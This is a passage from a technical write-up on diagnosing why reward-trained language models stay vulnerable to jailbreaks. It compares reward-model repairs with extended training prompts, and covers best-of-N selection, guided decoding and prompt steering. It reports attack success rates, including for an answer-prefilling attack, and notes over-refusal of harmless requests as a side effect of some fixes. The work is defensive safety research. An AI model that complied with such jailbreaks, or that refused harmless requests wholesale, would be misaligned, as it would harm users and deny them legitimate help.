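### The two-by-two experiment

A cleaner experiment would train four policies, one for each combination of old or repaired reward model and old or extended prompts. All four should start from the reference model, because the aim is to rerun the original training with one thing changed. Starting from the jailbroken policy would instead test whether new training can override what the policy has already learned.

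The table shows how often a jailbreak might succeed under each explanation. The numbers are invented, and every case starts from a success rate of 60%.

| Cause of the jailbreak | Old reward model, old prompts | Old reward model, extended prompts | Repaired reward model, old prompts | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward was right, but prompts were missing | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Reward was wrong on prompts that training used | 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
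| Reward was wrong and prompts were missing | 60% | 70% | 60% | 10% |
| Reward was right and prompts were present, but the policy did not learn | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the third row, extending the prompts alone makes things worse because the old reward model can now reward compliance with them. Repairing the reward model alone has no effect because it never scores responses to such prompts during training. In the last row, the developer has to examine how the policy learns, for example whether it ever samples a refusal.

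The results should be broken down by jailbreak. Suppose half the jailbreaks belong in the first row and half in the second. The average success rate would be 35% with either change alone and 10% with both. Each change completely fixes half the jailbreaks, but someone who saw only the averages might conclude that each one partly fixes all of them.

On HarmBench, the ARES results fill three of the four columns, with unsafe answers at 25% for the starting policy, 14% with new prompts alone and 5% with both changes. The interpretation depends on the missing figure, for the repaired reward model with the old prompts. If it were 16%, the two repairs would be working independently, since their separate gains of 11 and 9 points would add up to the full 20. If it were 25%, the drop from 14% to 5% would require both changes.

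The experiment would also need controls. Retraining a reward model changes its scores everywhere, so a developer should compare the repaired model with one retrained on the same amount of unrelated data. Every policy should get the same total amount of training, and the test jailbreaks should be of the same kind as the new prompts but not included in them. The tests should also include harmless requests, to detect policies that simply refuse more of everything. In an ARES ablation, leaving out the data on mistaken refusals raised the StrongReject safety rate from 0.97 to 0.99, but nearly doubled refusals of harmless requests, from 0.10 to 0.19.

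Pandit and colleagues ran a two-by-two experiment, but both of their changes were to the reward. One replaced Safe-RLHF's cost model with a classifier trained on absolute labels of harm. The other replaced Safe-RLHF's adjustable weight on harm with a fixed penalty that applies only when harm exceeds the allowed level. People then judged whether the trained policies' answers were safe.

| | Safe-RLHF's adjustable weight | Fixed penalty |
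|---|---|---|
| **Safe-RLHF's cost model** | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| **New cost model** | 75.3% | 93.6% |

The two changes gain 6.3 and 11.3 points separately, but 29.6 together. About 12 points therefore depend on the combination, and there is no fair way to divide them between the two changes. The share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 59.2% to 90.3%, so the policies did not just refuse more.

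This result is the strongest evidence here that a better reward can fix many failures without new training prompts for the policy. It may overstate the effect, because the test prompts came from the same curated collection as the new cost model's training data. The test prompts included ordinary requests as well as jailbreaks.

On 1,000 labelled answers from Safe-RLHF's test data, the old cost model flagged all 534 harmful answers, but also 422 of the 466 harmless ones. A developer who scored only jailbreak outputs would have missed this weakness. If the cost model also penalizes refusals, training gives the policy less incentive to refuse.

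### Letting the reward model choose an answer

Training four policies is expensive, and a cheaper test leaves the policy and the reward model unchanged. The developer samples several of the policy's answers to a jailbreak and selects the one the reward model scores highest, a procedure called best-of-N sampling. People or a separate judge then check whether that answer is safe.

If the reward model picks a safe answer, it can evidently recognize a better alternative among answers the policy already gives. This is a fairer comparison than one with a polished refusal written by a researcher. If it picks a harmful answer although a safe one was available, that suggests a blind spot. If no safe answer was sampled, the reward model had nothing better to choose and the test says nothing about it. A strong jailbreak makes this likely, for the same reason that reinforcement learning struggles to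 find refusals to reinforce. The chance of a harmful result is therefore a sum of two parts:

$$\Pr(\text{harmful answer chosen}) = \Pr(\text{no safe answer sampled}) + \Pr(\text{safe answer sampled, but a harmful one scores highest})$$

In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 714 prompts from jailbreak and harmful-request benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 removed the answers it classified as unsafe, and a reward model chose one of the rest. A separate classifier then judged whether the chosen answer was harmful. They repeated the selection with a second reward model, keeping the answers, the filter and the harm labels the same.

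| | Beaver reward model | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers chosen from 1 sample | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Harmful answers chosen from 256 samples | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| – because no safe answer was available | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| – because a harmful answer outscored the safe ones | 11.7% | 5.3% |

(The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding, and the rates exclude prompts for which the filter removed every answer.)

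Given identical answers to choose from, Beaver picked a harmful one about twice as often as Skywork. Choosing among more answers made the results more harmful with Beaver and less harmful with Skywork. These results don't explain why Qwen2.5 complies, since there is no indication that either reward model was used to train it. Beaver is also only the helpfulness reward model from Safe-RLHF, which uses a separate cost model for safety. Qwen2.5 already answered most of these prompts safely, so a lack of safe answers was rarely the problem, though it could be the main problem against a jailbreak that nearly always works.

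A reward model can also fail this test even if it isn't wrong very often. Suppose ten samples contain nine harmful answers and one refusal. If the reward model ranks the refusal above each harmful answer with 90% probability, and its errors are independent, the refusal beats all nine only 39% of the time. More samples make a safe answer more likely to appear, but they also give the reward model more chances to make a mistake. Wachi and colleagues show how large this effect can be. If 1% of the policy's answers are harmful but outscore every safe answer, best-of-N picks one of them at least 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% of the time with 500. A developer should therefore run the test with several sample sizes and record how many safe answers each set contained.

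Pandit and colleagues prove a guarantee for a similar procedure, which subtracts a penalty for excess harm from each answer's helpfulness score. With a large enough penalty, the chosen answer's harm score stays close to the allowed limit if at least one sampled answer is within that limit. The guarantee covers the harm score, so its value depends on how accurately the cost model scores harm. In a test with ten answers to each of 80 prompts, an expert judged 76 of their system's chosen answers safe, compared with 49 of Safe-RLHF's. Each system used its own policy and its own scoring models, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the policy or the scoring models made the difference.

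*Saffron-1* also tested best-of-N against the attack that supplies the opening words of the answer. Using Llama Guard 3 1B to choose among complete answers cut the attack's success rate against Llama 3 8B from 89.7% to 58.2% on one set of requests and from 66.0% to 28.5% on another. The classifier could therefore find a safer answer in many cases without any change to the policy. In the remaining cases, either Llama 3 produced no safe continuation or the classifier scored a harmful one higher, but the reported success rates do not distinguish between these failures.

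### Steering the answer as the policy writes it

Reward-guided decoding can help when complete safe answers are too rare to sample. Instead of waiting for a finished answer, it uses the reward to influence each token. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) describes one such method, Immune, which ranks each candidate token $y_i$ by

$$\log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + w\,R(x, y_{<i}, y_i)$$

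The first term is the log-probability that the policy gives the token after the prompt $x$ and the answer so far, $y_{<i}$. $R$ is a safety score for continuing with that token, and $w$ sets the strength of the steering. Suppose a jailbreak makes a compliant opening 10,000 times as likely as a refusal. The difference in log-probability is 9.2, so if the refusal scores 2 points higher on $R$, its total is higher once $w$ exceeds 4.6.

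This resembles the formula for the ideal policy, which adds the reward divided by $\beta$ to the reference model's log-probability. A developer could therefore steer the reference model with $w$ set to $1/\beta$ to estimate roughly what perfect training on that prompt would have produced, although reward models' scores for unfinished answers are only approximate.

A poor result from guided decoding does not prove that the reward is at fault. In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the Args method on Qwen2.5-7B, with a guard model supplying the reward. Even at its strongest setting, Args left 11.59% of answers harmful, compared with 12.28% without steering. They then used the guard model to check each answer as it was being generated. When it detected harm, the system deleted the last 40 tokens and applied Args only to the replacement, for up to five attempts. This cut the rate to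 6.59%. The guard model could evidently detect much of the harm, but steering every token had made poor use of that information.

Strong steering can also remove harm by ruining the text. Hu and colleagues also tried pushing the policy away from the predictions of a deliberately unsafe model. This cut the rate of harmful answers to 6.55%, but the answers' win rate against GPT-4o fell almost to zero. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports a similar problem with Args. As the steering got stronger, the average reward rose, but GPT-4 rated fewer than 40% of the answers as at least equal to the unsteered model's. Limiting the reward for each token reduced the problem. A developer who uses guided decoding as a diagnostic therefore has to check that the safe answers are still coherent.

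*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) steers the prompt instead of the answer. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and slightly alters the numbers that represent each prompt inside the model until OpenAI's moderation tool gives the answer a low harm score. On 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, the number of flagged answers fell to zero for four of the five models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which had started with 218. For the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, it fell from 278 to 59.

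These results suggest that a policy can be very close to giving a safer answer even when a jailbreak succeeds, which would fit a failure to generalize. But the same moderation tool both guided the changes and measured the results, so the experiment cannot reveal harm that the tool misses. That could be a lot, given how many successful jailbreaks the tool missed in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*
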